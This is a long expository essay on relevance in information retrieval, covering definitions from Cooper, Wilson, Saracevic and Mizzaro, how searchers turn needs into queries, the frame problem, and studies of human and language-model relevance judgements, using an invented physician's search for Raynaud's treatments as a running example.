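# Relevance in information retrieval as a model for tools without goals of their own

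## Relevance as a relation to a person's need

In information retrieval, relevance is the relation between an item of information and the need of the person looking for it. Information retrieval is the study and building of systems that search collections of documents, from the mechanised indexes of the 1950s to web search engines. The mathematician Calvin Mooers coined the name soon after the Second World War. Librarians had long catalogued what documents were about, but they left the search to the reader. Mooers and his contemporaries wanted to specify the search as well, so they had to ask which of the retrieved documents were any good. The information scientist Saracevic (2007) reports that the first discussions concerned "false drops", the unwanted documents that the new systems retrieved along with wanted ones. Experiments on how people judge relevance followed in the 1960s.

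Some philosophers hold that only a being with concerns of its own can tell what matters. A web search engine picks out relevant pages from billions, apparently without having any concerns of its own. Whether it is a counterexample depends on what relevance is and how much people do to establish it.

### One search and its parts

A physician has a patient with Raynaud's syndrome, a condition in which the fingers turn painfully cold. Gloves have not helped, and she wants to know what else to try. The patient already has low blood pressure and takes a daily pill for migraine. The physician's *information need* is what she would have to learn to treat him. Her *query* is what she types into a search system, "Raynaud syndrome treatment". The query leaves out the blood pressure, the migraine pill and everything she already knows.

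Need and query can differ even more than that, because people misread their own needs. The computer scientist Mizzaro, in *How many relevances in information retrieval?*, describes a student whose professor assigns him a paper on artificial intelligence and information filtering. The student confuses filtering with retrieval and asks an intermediary for documents on artificial intelligence and information retrieval, and the intermediary enters a matching query. Documents that fit this query perfectly may not help him, because he first has to learn what information filtering is. The physician would be in the same position if the migraine pill were causing the cold fingers, because she would need to learn that but is looking for treatments.

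An item has *topical relevance* when it is about the subject of the query. It has *user-relative relevance* when it serves this person's need in this situation, and its *utility* is how much it actually helps her with the task. A *relevance judgement* is a recorded decision, by a person or a model, on how relevant an item is to a stated need. Five invented documents show how these can differ.

| Document | About the subject of the query? | Serves this physician's need? | Utility |
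| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survey of how common Raynaud's syndrome is in different countries | Yes | No | None |
| Treatment guideline that she read last week | Yes | No, she knows it | None |
| Trial of a drug that warms the fingers and lowers blood pressure | Yes | Only as a warning | Small |
| Trial of a drug that leaves blood pressure alone | Yes | Yes | High if the drug works for him, little if he cannot tolerate it |
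| Safety report that lists cold fingers as a side effect of his migraine pill and never mentions Raynaud's syndrome | No | Yes | Perhaps the highest of all |

In 1994, Dagobert Soergel proposed that the kinds of relevance nest inside one another. In his scheme, a pertinent item is a topical item that the user can also understand and use, and an item with utility is a pertinent item that also tells the user something new. The safety report does not fit this scheme if "topical" means "about the subject", because it is useful without being topical. But Soergel's wording is looser, and he counts an item as topically relevant if it can help to answer the user's question. Saracevic calls topical relevance weak and relevance beyond the topic strong, and assigns the weak kind to systems and the strong kind to people.

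Two measures tell an engineer how well a search went. *Precision* is the share of retrieved items that are relevant, and *recall* is the share of relevant items that the system retrieved. Van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Evaluation* writes A for the set of relevant documents and B for the set of retrieved ones, which gives

precision = |A ∩ B| / |B|, and recall = |A ∩ B| / |A|.

Suppose the collection holds 20 documents on treating Raynaud's syndrome, and the physician's query returns ten documents, six of them on that subject. Precision is 6/10, or 0.6, and recall is 6/20, or 0.3. If only documents that serve this physician count as relevant, and the collection holds four of these, one of which is in her results, precision falls to 0.1 and recall to 0.25, although the system and its results are the same. Whoever judged the documents determined A, the set of relevant ones, and van Rijsbergen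 notes that the rival measures depend just as much on a determination of relevance.

### From the document to the relation

Relevance can be treated as a relation to a person's need or, like a subject heading, as a property a document has whether or not anybody is looking for it. *Relevance* (Mizzaro, 1997), a survey of about 160 papers, dates the explicit discussion to a 1958 conference, where Brian Vickery distinguished relevance to a subject from "user relevance", which concerns what the user needs. Robert Fairthorne argued in 1963 that relevance should be measured only from the words of the document and the request. He thought that once the reader's individuality counts, any text is relevant to any request from some point of view. That is a fair worry, since a relation that holds between every text and every request can't help anyone choose among texts.

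William Cooper offered a relation strict enough to meet it in *A definition of relevance for information retrieval* (1971). He built it on logical consequence. Take a store of sentences and a yes-or-no question. The question yields two *component statements*, the sentence that answers yes and its negation. A set of stored sentences is a *premiss set* for a component statement if the statement follows logically from the set. The premiss set is *minimal* if the statement would no longer follow after the loss of any one member. A stored sentence is then *logically relevant* to an information need if and only if it belongs to some minimal premiss set for some component statement of that need. Mizzaro puts the condition in symbols. For a stored sentence s and a component statement r,

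s is relevant to r if and only if there is a set M with s ∈ M, M ⊨ r and M − {s} ⊭ r,

where ⊨ means "has as a logical consequence". A document is relevant if it contains at least one relevant sentence.

Suppose the physician asks whether nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, widens the small arteries of the fingers, and the store contains three sentences: "Nifedipine is a calcium-channel blocker", "All calcium-channel blockers widen the small arteries of the fingers" and "Raynaud's syndrome is more common in cold countries". The first two sentences together entail the answer yes, and neither does so alone, so both are relevant. The third is not relevant, because the answer follows without it. Without Cooper's minimality requirement, the third sentence would also count as relevant, as would every other sentence in the store, because adding a premise to a valid deduction leaves it valid.

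The example also shows why logical relevance cannot be a property of the sentence. Without the general statement about calcium-channel blockers in the store, the same sentence about nifedipine would not be relevant to the question.

Cooper claimed mathematical precision for his definition only in systems that answer yes-or-no questions in a formal language. For documents in ordinary English, he offered it as a conceptual help. Medical journals also contradict one another, and in classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so on a literal reading two contradictory sentences are relevant to every question. More important for the physician, the definition depends on her question but not on what she already knows, so a sentence she learned in medical school is as relevant as one that would surprise her. Cooper recognized this, and in 1973 he distinguished logical relevance from utility,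 which also depends on factors such as a document's accuracy, credibility and recency. He argued that retrieval systems should be evaluated by utility.

Patrick Wilson, a philosopher who taught at Berkeley's library school, added the person to the definition of relevance. His *situational relevance* (1973) relates information to a particular user's situation, including her goals and the information she already has. He also added probability and inductive logic to Cooper's deduction. The trial of the drug that lowers blood pressure is logically relevant to the question of whether any drug warms the fingers. For this patient, it is situationally relevant as a reason to look elsewhere. The guideline is not situationally relevant, because the physician already knows it.

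Wilson was building on his 1968 book, which, as White explains in *Patrick Wilson*, distinguishes two powers a reader might have over a body of writings. *Descriptive control* is the power to call up every text that fits a neutral description, such as containing a given word. *Exploitative control* is the power to obtain the best textual means to one's end, whatever it is. Wilson thought that people want descriptive control only because they lack exploitative control and have to search through the neutrally described texts themselves. The physician who types a three-word query is exercising descriptive control but would much rather have the best thing to read.

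Saracevic's framework makes room for all of these definitions. His review of 1975 gave a pattern into which, he found, nearly every proposed definition fits: relevance is the A of a B existing between a C and a D, as determined by an E. For the physician, it might be the *degree* of *usefulness* existing between an *article* and her *problem*, as determined by *her*. For an engineer who tests a search system, it might be the *degree* of *correspondence* between a *document* and a *query*, as determined by a hired *judge*. Both people use the word correctly, and they may disagree about every document in the list. In 2007 Saracevic sorted the relations into five kinds:

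- *System or algorithmic relevance* relates a query to the items that a given procedure retrieves or fails to retrieve.
- *Topical relevance* relates the subject of the query to the subject of the item.
- *Cognitive relevance*, or pertinence, relates the item to what the user knows. Last week's guideline has lost it.
- *Situational relevance* relates the item to the task or problem at hand. Saracevic gives "utility" as another name for it, though a document can suit the problem and still fail to help in the end.
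- *Affective relevance* relates the item to the user's goals, emotions and motivations, such as the physician's wish to be done with the matter before her next appointment.

Saracevic also distinguishes between creating and deriving relevance. A retrieval system creates relevance by using an algorithm to match items to a query, while a person derives it by relating the results to her problem and to what she knows. He treats this distinction as a continuum and says that a searcher with little expertise constructs relevance much as an automaton does. The physician's receptionist would do this if he ran the search for her and picked out every title containing the word "Raynaud".

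Mizzaro's scheme shows most clearly how far the system's relation lies from the user's. One side of the relation can be a surrogate (such as a title or an abstract), a document, or the information that a reader takes from it. The other side can be the query, the request in ordinary language, the need as the user perceives it, or the real need. The relation can concern the topic, the task, the context, or any combination of these. That makes 84 kinds of relevance at any one moment, and relevance can also change over time, since a paper that baffles the physician on Monday may help her on Friday. On Mizzaro's account, a retrieval system judges the relevance of a surrogate to the first query with respect to topic alone. The user cares about the relevance of the information received to the real need, at the end of the search, with respect to topic, task and context together. These two kinds of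 relevance stand at opposite ends of the scheme, and the second is harder to measure. David Ellis spoke in 1984 of a paradox of relevance, that the closer one comes to real relevance, the less one can measure it.

### The frame problem and the claim about stakes

Logicians have struggled for some 2,000 years with the question of when a premise is relevant to a conclusion. A much newer question, which philosophers have discussed as the frame problem, is how a mind or machine finds what bears on a task without checking everything it knows. The frame problem began in 1969 as a technical puzzle in logic-based artificial intelligence, where researchers described actions in formulae. A formula for moving an object specifies that its position changes, but it does not rule out that its colour changes too, so the designer has to add that it does not. With M actions and N properties, this takes nearly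 M × N additional formulae. Logicians have more or less solved that puzzle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* distinguishes it from the broader problem that philosophers saw behind it.

When a robot takes a teacup out of a cupboard, it has to update the recorded position of the cup, and of a spoon if one was lying in it, but not the room temperature. A robot with a few dozen facts can check them all, but one that stored as many facts as a person knows would never finish. Telling it to consider only the relevant facts just restates the problem, because relevance varies with the task. The cup can now be filled, which matters for making tea, and the shelf under it is now bare, which matters for cleaning the cupboard. The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of artificial intelligence, saw a regress here. To identify the relevant facts, the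 machine has to recognise its context, but to recognise the context it has to pick out the relevant features, and for that it needs a broader context.

People seem to escape the regress. Dreyfus and another American philosopher, John Haugeland, argued that they do so because they always start from within some context. Their bodies, their projects and the people they look after make some things strike them as important and others as trivial. The physician thinks of the blood pressure and not of the colour of the patient's coat because she does not want to harm him. On this view, things are relevant only to a being for whom something is at stake. Nothing is at stake for a computer, so it cannot find facts relevant itself, even when its programmers give it facts that they found relevant.

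### The argument from search engines

The definitions from information science supply the material for a reply:

1. Relevance relates an item to someone's need.
2. A device can track a relation between items and a need without having the need.
3. Search engines do so.
4. Hence *relevance competence*, which is reliably picking out what serves a given purpose, whoever's purpose it is, does not require concerns of one's own.

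Few information scientists would dispute the first step. Saracevic points out that relevance always involves a "to", stated or implied. He also counts intention among its attributes, and in *Relevance reconsidered* (1996) he explains intention as objectives, roles and expectations. The definitions require only that somebody has the intention, not that whoever or whatever does the picking has it, so they are not a concession to Dreyfus and Haugeland, though they may sound like one.

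A smoke alarm is enough to establish the second step, because it detects fires, which matter very much to the people asleep upstairs but not to the alarm. But an alarm responds to one fixed sign of one fixed need, and its makers knew both in advance. Dreyfus made a similar criticism of the robots of the 1990s, which he thought responded to fixed, isolable features of their surroundings and not to context or changing significance. So the second step is true of some relations, but the alarm doesn't establish whether it is true of one as changeable as user-relative relevance.

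The argument therefore depends mostly on its third step. That step is hard to deny for topical relevance, but much less obvious for the relation between a safety report on migraine pills and one physician's unspoken need. Saracevic thought in 2007 that systems construct only the weak kind of relevance. He was writing about systems that worked largely by matching words, so his verdict is evidence about those systems, not about every possible one. Philosophers also dispute whether success at search bears on the frame problem.

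Even if all the steps hold, the conclusion is compatible with part of the opposing view. "Things are relevant only to a being for whom something is at stake" can mean that nothing is ever relevant *to* a search engine. This is consistent with the argument, since its first step places the need in a person. The sentence can also mean that nothing without a stake could pick out what is relevant to somebody else. The conclusion contradicts only this second reading, which is the one that matters to anyone who wants to know what a tool without goals can do.

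The phrase "without goals" is ambiguous, because people use "goal" for three different things when they talk about a search engine. Its *objective* is the quantity that engineers built or trained it to raise, such as a ranking score. The *operator's goals* are what the company wants from running it, which may be advertising revenue or the physician's return the next day. A *concern of its own* would be something that matters to the system itself, so that success or failure makes a difference to it. A ranking program can have an objective and an operator with goals but no concern of its own. If it puts the safety report on the ninth page of results, its evaluation score may drop, the company may lose a customer, and the physician fails the patient, whose fingers stay cold. It is hard to name anything that has gone worse for the program. The field's ordinary language blurs this distinction.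 Saracevic, for example, writes of an intent concerning relevance on the computer's side of a search as well as the user's, and the natural reading is that this intent belongs to the system's designers.

Two questions remain open. The first is how a search engine can track the relation between documents and the physician's need when her three words don't state that need. The system has to get the missing information elsewhere, perhaps from the wording of the documents or the recorded choices of other people. If it comes mostly from people who had something at stake, Dreyfus and Haugeland can answer that the search engine's competence derives from theirs. The second question is whether the searcher always has a need that the system could track. The physician has a patient, a complaint and a fairly clear idea of what success would be. A scientist starting an inquiry may have none of these,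 as in the work that led Don Swanson to his discovery about Raynaud's syndrome, and then nothing yet fills the D in Saracevic's pattern.

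## How a searcher turns a need into a query

A query is the last stage of a process that begins before the searcher can put her need into words. In *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968), the librarian Robert Taylor distinguished four levels of a question, which the physician's search illustrates.

- The *visceral need* is the actual but unexpressed lack. It may be only a vague dissatisfaction, which the person probably couldn't put into words. The physician is uneasy about a man whose fingers still hurt in thick gloves.
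- The *conscious need* is the description in the person's head, which is probably ambiguous and rambling. The gloves haven't worked, he feels faint when he stands up, another drug might make that worse, and it is odd that the trouble began only last year.
- The *formalized need* is a rational statement of the question in concrete terms: "Which treatments for Raynaud's syndrome suit a man with low blood pressure who takes a daily pill for migraine?"
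- The *compromised need* is the question as the person presents it to the system, recast to fit what she expects its files to deliver: "Raynaud syndrome treatment".

Each step loses information. The conscious need leaves out whatever the physician has sensed but not noticed. When she formalizes it, she drops her puzzlement about last year because it doesn't belong in a question about treatments, although it might have led her to the migraine pill. The final step removes the patient altogether. *Investigating the Anomalous States of Knowledge Hypothesis in a Real-Life Problem Situation* attributes this last loss to users' belief that the system won't process their needs unless they code them. For most of the history of retrieval, they were right. Someone who types a full paragraph to a language model can now skip the final step, but the paragraph still lacks whatever the earlier steps left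 out.

Taylor had worked out the levels before this study and treated them as convenient points on a continuum. They describe the process, but he had no measurements of how much people lose between one level and the next.

### What a reference librarian asks

Taylor's new evidence was about how librarians get from a query to the need behind it. He taped interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with special librarians, who serve the staff of a company or a laboratory, and with other information specialists. They told him that people seldom start by asking for what they want. One request for a directory address turned into a search on moulds, and a request to check whether a certain place existed turned into a search on rat repellents. People tend to state the compromised need first, in confident and specific terms, and a skilled librarian works back from it to the formalized need or even the conscious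 one. Taylor used the interviews to identify five kinds of information that librarians collect in this process.

| What the librarian tries to establish | What the physician might answer |
| --- | --- |
| The limits and structure of the subject | Treatment of Raynaud's syndrome, mainly drugs |
| Her purpose | She has to decide what to prescribe for a patient who also takes a pill for migraine |
| Her background | She is a physician and read the treatment guideline last week |
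| How the question fits the organisation of the files | She remembers a useful trial in a rheumatology journal |
| What kind of answer she would accept | A review or a trial that she can read before his next appointment |

Taylor considered the purpose probably the most critical of the five. He observed that people often can't define what they want but can discuss why they need it. The physician may well mention the migraine pill when she describes her patient, though she has no reason to when she describes the literature she is looking for. The exchange has to go both ways. One librarian told Taylor that a written question didn't help at all because it gave her no feedback.

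These are librarians' accounts of their own skill, and Taylor did not compare searches with and without such an interview. He also chose special librarians partly because their clients are highly motivated and have some idea of what answer they would accept. Still, the accounts give a plausible list of what a query lacks.

### Searching for what one cannot specify

Taylor's librarians assumed that patient questioning could uncover what a searcher needed, but Nicholas Belkin doubted that searchers have a precise need to begin with. In 1980 he proposed that a search starts from an *anomalous state of knowledge*, in which a person recognises that what she knows is inadequate for a problem but generally can't specify what information would help. Specifying it would take some of the knowledge she lacks. For example, to ask for the safety report on migraine pills, the physician would already have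 to suspect the pill.

Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982), in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, used the idea to criticize the *best-match principle*, which nearly all retrieval systems of the time followed. The principle holds that the best response to a request is the text whose representation most closely matches it. This assumes that the user can state every significant aspect of her problem, since the system can't match an aspect that she leaves out. It also treats her request as a kind of small version of the ideal document. Belkin, Oddy and Brooks saw no reason to expect the two texts to look alike, because a document sets out what its author knows and the user is asking about something she doesn't know. They accepted that some people can say precisely what they require.

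They suggested instead that the system ask for a description of the problem and let the retrieval program work out what might resolve it. This idea has merit because the physician can list the migraine pill among the facts of the case without knowing that it matters, and the system can then look for connections she hasn't made.

To see whether such descriptions were usable, Belkin and colleagues recorded 27 people, 23 of them clients of a University of London search service and four of them master's students. The interviewer asked each person to talk informally about the research, the problem behind the search and the information wanted. The researchers added eight written requests from the service's files. A program then turned each statement into a network of words. Each time two significant words occurred near each other, it gave the pair a score of

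100 / (1 + r),

where r is 1 for adjacent words, 2 for other words in the same sentence and 3 for words in neighbouring sentences of the same paragraph. The sum of these scores was the strength of the link. Two words that stood side by side once and in neighbouring sentences once would have a strength of 50 + 25 = 75.

The researchers drew the 40 strongest links of each statement and counted the words, N, that these links connected. Forty links require at least ten words, because nine words form only 36 pairs. So they scored each network as N − 10, with 0 for the most tightly connected statement possible and higher scores for more scattered ones. The statement of a student who was surveying the information services of professional institutes in business management had a network of 25 words and scored 15. One statement scored 0, and the researchers also found it unusually well defined when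 they read it. They thought only two of the 35 needs suited best-match retrieval.

That proportion rests on the researchers' intuition about a small group of people, most of whom had brought a research problem to a professional search service. The score also measures how scattered a person's words are, and someone who knows exactly what she wants may still ramble. The study didn't retrieve any documents, so it doesn't show that a system built on problem descriptions would have found better ones. Still, the study makes it hard to assume that a researcher's typical request fully specifies what they need.

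### A need that changes as she reads

Even a perfect description of the need at the start of a search may be out of date by the end. Bates (1989), in *The design of browsing and berrypicking techniques for the online search interface*, criticised what she called the classic model of retrieval, in which a user presents one query and receives one set of documents. She proposed a model of *evolving search*, in which each new piece of information can give the searcher new ideas and a new conception of the query. The searcher also collects useful items one at a time along the way, which Bates called *berrypicking* because it resembles picking blueberries from scattered bushes.

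Suppose the physician starts with "Raynaud syndrome treatment" and saves a trial of a drug that doesn't affect blood pressure. The trial's introduction mentions that certain medicines can cause the condition. She searches for those medicines, finds the safety report and realises that the patient may need one fewer drug. A better-worded request for treatments would not have expressed the need behind her second search, because she didn't have that need yet.

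Systems of the period could already improve a query during a search. In *relevance feedback*, which the computer scientist Gerard Salton had developed in the 1960s, the user marks the good documents in a first set of results, and the system uses them to revise the query. Bates pointed out that this procedure assumes a fixed need that the query represents badly. A participant in one of Salton's experiments who changed her mind after reading a few documents would have violated the design. Precision and recall also assume a fixed need, because the set of relevant documents changes when the physician moves from treatments to causes.

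Searchers also change their methods. Bates listed six that people widely use: following footnotes back to earlier work, finding later work that cites a known item, reading through the volumes of a central journal, scanning the shelves near a useful book, looking up a subject in an index, and looking for other work by the same author. Only the subject search resembles the classic model. In a survey of social science faculty that Bates cites, over 87% said they got their references from abstracting journals only occasionally, rarely or never. Her evidence came largely from academics who used printed sources, and she suggested that her model might also apply to other people. She still accepted the classic model for short, direct searches.

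Searchers sometimes change a query because they can't find an answer, rather than because they have learned something. Taylor had about 20 undergraduates at an engineering school record their own searches. One wanted to know how the amplifier in a particular computer memory unit worked, ran out of specific sources, and asked instead how such amplifiers work in general, which was easier to answer from the library. A system that records only the sequence of queries can't readily distinguish a searcher who has learned something from one who has settled for an easier question.

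### How search engines cope with short queries

Many people who use a web search engine know exactly what they want, as Andrei Broder pointed out in *A taxonomy of web search* (2002), which sorts queries by purpose. With a *navigational* query, the user wants to reach a particular site. Someone who types an airline's name to find its home page, for example, has specified her need almost completely. With an *informational* query, the user wants to learn something she expects to find on one or more pages. With a *transactional* query, she wants to do something on the web, such as shop or download a file. Broder read 400 queries from the log of AltaVista, an early search engine, and classed about 20% as navigational, 48% as informational and 30% as transactional. The proportions are old, and he had to infer each purpose from a few words, but they are enough to show that Belkin and colleagues'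 finding about researchers doesn't carry over to web search as a whole.

The physician's query is informational, and an engine has several ways to make up for what the words of such a query leave out. Query suggestions draw largely on what other people have typed. If the list under her search box includes "medicines that cause Raynaud's", she may recognise a question she would not have thought to ask. This helps somewhat with Belkin's problem, because people can often recognise what they could not have specified.

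Personalisation uses information about the searcher, such as her location or her earlier searches, to choose among the possible meanings of her words. It might place drug trials above leaflets for patients because she usually opens trials. It helps less with the facts of this case, since her earlier searches were about other patients.

A search engine can also prompt the searcher for details of what she needs. Taylor considered this in 1968, when the nearest thing to a conversational computer was ELIZA, a program that replied by rearranging the user's typed sentences. He thought a machine might already help with the subject, the wording and the kind of answer she expected. He was more doubtful that it could help with her purpose, but suggested that a program like ELIZA could prompt her with "What do you intend to do with this information?" and pick out useful terms from the reply. Even if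 the program could do little with the reply, he thought the question might make her define and analyse her inquiry.

Language models can do much more with the reply, so the harder part is now choosing the question. A clarifying question is worth the searcher's time only if different answers would lead to different results. The answer to "Is this for you or for a patient?" determines whether the system should return leaflets or trials. The physician most needs to be asked "Does he take any regular medicines?", but that question looks pointless to anyone who doesn't know that medicines can cause the condition. To choose it, the system has to use that connection, which it can get from medical texts or from the questions other people asked in similar cases. Choosing the question is a small instance of the frame problem, because the system has to pick out the one fact that matters from all those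 the query omits.

### An experiment on filling in the need

*Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments* (Keller, Fröbe and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about how much of a purpose a system can reconstruct from the query alone, although the experiment concerned the evaluation of search systems and not live searches. The Text Retrieval Conference, a series of shared evaluations that began in 1992, traditionally describes each need in three parts. The *title* is a short query, the *description* explains what the user has in mind, and the *narrative* often gives criteria for which documents are relevant. Many newer test collections take their queries from search engine logs and have no descriptions or narratives. Researchers who use language models as relevance judges often give them only the query.

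Keller and colleagues had language models write the missing parts. In some versions the writing model received only the query. In others it also received up to five documents that people had judged relevant, up to five judged not relevant, or both. Four openly available models then used these texts to help them judge documents. The researchers compared the models' judgements with those of human assessors on 43 queries from 2019 and 54 from 2020, all from the log of the search engine Bing. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement. The results for gpt-oss-120b, one of the two larger models, were as follows.

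| What the judging model received | Kappa, 2019 queries | Kappa, 2020 queries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The query alone | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| A need written from the query alone | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| A need written from the query, one relevant document and one non-relevant document | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| A need written from the query and five documents of each kind | 0.44 | 0.46 |

When the writing model had only the query, its elaboration brought the judgements no closer to the human ones in 2019 and hardly any closer in 2020. Agreement clearly improved when the model also had example documents. This makes sense because the judging model already had the query, and a paraphrase of it adds no evidence about the searcher, while a document that a person has accepted or rejected does. But on an older collection, agreement was substantially lower when the models wrote needs without the query, and little better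 than chance when they wrote them only from non-relevant documents. The gains from examples were also modest. Across the judging models, using both relevant and non-relevant examples raised kappa by about 0.03 in 2019 and 0.02 in 2020 over needs written from the query alone, after adjustment for the models and the number of examples.

The older collection, from 2004, has descriptions and narratives written by people. With these, gpt-oss-120b reached a kappa of 0.56. With a need written from the query alone it reached 0.31, and with example documents of both kinds it reached 0.44 at best. For the newer topics in this collection, the people who wrote the needs also judged documents, so their narratives record criteria they meant to apply. When a model tried to reconstruct the descriptions and narratives of these topics from the title, its descriptions were closer in meaning to the originals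 (a similarity score of 0.67) than its narratives were (0.55). Apparently a query conveys the subject fairly well but the standard for a useful answer much less well.

Formalized needs also led the four judging models to count fewer documents as relevant and to agree more with each other. With only the query, the models together counted 71% of the documents as relevant in 2019 and 63% in 2020. With a full description and narrative, the shares fell to 60% and 51%, closer to the human shares of 44% and 32%. Agreement among the models rose from 0.39 to 0.43 and from 0.43 to 0.49 on a related measure. Greater agreement is useful for an evaluation, which needs consistent judges, but it doesn't show that the models grasped the purpose better. Any shared set of criteria would tend to make judges more consistent, including a set that the searcher would reject.

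The physician's search shows how that could happen. Given the query "Raynaud syndrome treatment", a model might write that relevant documents report the effects of treatments for Raynaud's syndrome. That narrative probably fits most people who type those words. But judges who followed it would agree more firmly that the safety report on migraine pills is irrelevant, and the physician would lose her most useful document. Keller and colleagues themselves warn that one can't infer a particular person's need from a written topic, even when the topic yields the right judgements. Nobody could check the searchers' needs for the Bing queries, because the assessors weren't the people who had typed them.

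### What the person supplies and what the system fills in

The physician's words give the subject of her search, and a system can infer her likely purpose from other people's searches. People who typed the same words usually wanted something similar, so the system can suggest what they searched for next. This works well when her need is typical. If the migraine pill is a common cause of cold fingers, earlier searchers may have typed "Raynaud" and then the name of the pill.

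None of them could have recorded that this patient takes it. That fact, his blood pressure and the failure of the gloves have to come from her, from him or from his medical file. She also decides whether his cold fingers are worth a search, whether a new fact has changed the question, and when she has read enough to act. A system with the file and a record of her aims could take over some of this work, but it would be using a purpose she gave it.

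When someone enters a query, a search engine responds to the need that people who use those words usually have, and adjusts for whatever this person adds. Much of what it fills in comes from earlier searchers, who had needs of their own. Dreyfus and Haugeland can use this as part of their reply.

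## How people and language models judge relevance

Someone has to decide which documents would meet a need before anyone can tell how well a search engine met it. The physician could decide this for her own search, but an engineer with forty versions of a ranking program can't ask her to read forty lists of results. Engineers therefore collect relevance judgements once and reuse them for every version. People made these judgements for half a century, and language models now make many of them.

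### What a test collection contains

A *test collection* consists of documents, stated needs and judgements of which documents are relevant to each need. An engineer runs a system on each need, scores the results against the judgements using a measure such as precision, and averages the scores. Anyone can repeat this years later with a new system, without users present.

The design goes back to tests that Cyril Cleverdon led at the Cranfield College of Aeronautics in England in the 1950s and 1960s. *Effects of Inconsistent Relevance Judgments on Information Retrieval Test Results* (Saracevic, 2008) reports that in the second series, researchers who had recently published aeronautics papers wrote down the problem that had led to their research, then judged how relevant a set of references was to it. Later collections relied mostly on stand-ins for the user, such as subject specialists, librarians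 or students, because people who need the information themselves are harder to recruit.

Nobody can judge millions of documents against every need. Voorhees's *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* explains how the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) gets around this by *pooling*. Each participating system submits its best results for every need. The organisers merge the top 100 from each system, remove duplicates and sort the rest by document number, so that the order doesn't reveal how any system ranked them. An assessor judges this pool, and every document outside it counts as not relevant. A later system therefore gets no credit for finding a relevant document that all the participating systems missed. The safety report on migraine pills could be missed this way because it never mentions Raynaud's syndrome.

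The method also makes assumptions about relevance. Saracevic (2007) lists five: relevance depends only on topic, a document is either relevant or not, people judge each document independently of the others, their judgements don't change over time, and judges agree with one another (or it makes no difference if they don't). He concluded from the experiments that none of these is true, but he also thought that tests built on them had greatly improved search systems.

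### Taube's objection

In 1965, Mortimer Taube objected that researchers were presenting subjective judgements as measurements, which he called the "pseudomathematics" of relevance. A precision of 0.6, for example, may mean that one person judged six of ten retrieved documents relevant. The score is still subjective, though it looks like a measurement of length or weight.

Taube's company, Documentation Inc., had helped to show how personal judgments of relevance can be. In the early 1950s, it was promoting an index of single words, while the Armed Services Technical Information Agency preferred subject headings. To compare the two methods, each side indexed the same 15,000 documents, searched them for the same 98 requests and judged the results. One side found 2,200 relevant documents and the other 1,998, but these were largely different documents. Each side then reconsidered the other's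 choices and accepted some of them, but they still agreed on only 30.9%, and the comparison failed.

According to Saracevic, later researchers learned never to use more than one judge for each information need. Using a single judge makes it possible to compute the scores, but it doesn't answer Taube's objection, because a different judge would still have produced different scores.

### What changes a person's judgement

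The US National Science Foundation paid for two large experiments on human judges, both published in 1967. Alan Rees and Douglas Schultz gave 153 people 16 documents on diabetes and asked how relevant each was to three successive stages of a real research project. Agreement within each group of judges was as follows.

| Group | Number of judges | Agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical experts who did research | 14 | 58% |
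| Medical experts who did not | 14 | 56% |
| Scientists | 29 | 55% |
| Medical residents | 25 | 51% |
| Medical students | 29 | 50% |
| Medical librarians who did searches | 21 | 44% |
| Medical librarians who did not | 21 | 40% |

Carlos Cuadra and Robert Katter had 230 psychology students rate nine journal abstracts against eight short statements of need. They sorted the students into four levels of experience. The correlations between judges were 0.41, 0.41, 0.49 and 0.44, from the least experienced level to the most.

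Knowledge of the subject seems to help people agree, but the second experiment shows little of this effect, perhaps because all its judges were students of one field. Even the medical researchers were far from unanimous. Saracevic also found in later work that experts agree more than novices, and that novices accept more documents as relevant. He treats such generalisations as hypotheses because the experiments used different measures and mostly studied students.

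People disagree about relevance partly because they consider more than the topic. In 1991, Linda Schamber interviewed 30 people who used weather information, from spoken reports to maps, and sorted their reasons for calling something relevant into 22 categories. Carol Barry did the same in 1994 with 18 academics who had requested literature searches, and found 23 categories. When the two compared their lists, they found ten criteria in common, even though they had studied very different kinds of information. Across 16 studies of this kind, people named much the same criteria but gave them different weights. For example, university teachers cared much more about a source's authority than children did.

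The physician might pass over one trial on her subject because it is 20 years old, another because she can't get the full text and a third because she distrusts the journal. Topic still matters a great deal to most people. In 2006, Yunjie Xu and Zhiwei Chen asked 132 students to search the web and evaluate two documents each, and found that relevance was most strongly associated with topicality and novelty, and less strongly with reliability and understandability.

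The order in which people see documents also affects their judgments. In one experiment, students rated the same 15 document descriptions, some starting with the most relevant and others with the least. From this and three related experiments, Saracevic concludes that people more readily accept documents they see early, though order makes no difference when there are only a few documents. A user who judges a search engine's results in ranked order may therefore make the ranking look better than it is.

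Judgements also change while people work. Pertti Vakkari and Nanna Hakala followed 11 students preparing research proposals for a master's thesis. The students judged 23% of the references relevant at the start, 11% in the middle and 13% at the end, although their criteria changed only slightly. They apparently became stricter as they learned what they were looking for. Another study followed 22 graduate students through a semester's assignment. At the end, they still accepted 82% of the documents they had found relevant at the beginning, but they cited only 12% of them.

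People don't always judge the relevance of the same document the same way twice. In 1964, Resnick and Savage reported that 46 technical professionals had judged whether 34 reports and patent disclosures were relevant to their own interests, then repeated the task a month later. Those who read the full documents agreed with their earlier judgements 54% of the time, and those who saw only the citations did so 70% of the time. A month seems too short for changes in their interests to explain all of the disagreement, though they may explain some of it.

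Joseph Janes tested how well people can judge relevance for somebody else. He had 48 students and librarians judge 20 documents for each of two information needs, which the people who had those needs had already judged. Overall agreement was 57% for one need and 72% for the other. People can evidently recognise much of what serves another person's purpose, but they also miss a good deal.

### Why systems keep their order when assessors change

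Taube's objection would be very damaging if changing the assessor changed which system came out best. Harter (1996), in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, complained that researchers had hardly studied this, although they knew how much judgements vary. In one of the few earlier experiments, Lesk and Salton (1968) obtained two sets of judgements for 48 queries and found 30% agreement between them. Three retrieval techniques ranked in the same order under both sets, though the order of so few techniques can easily stay the same by chance.

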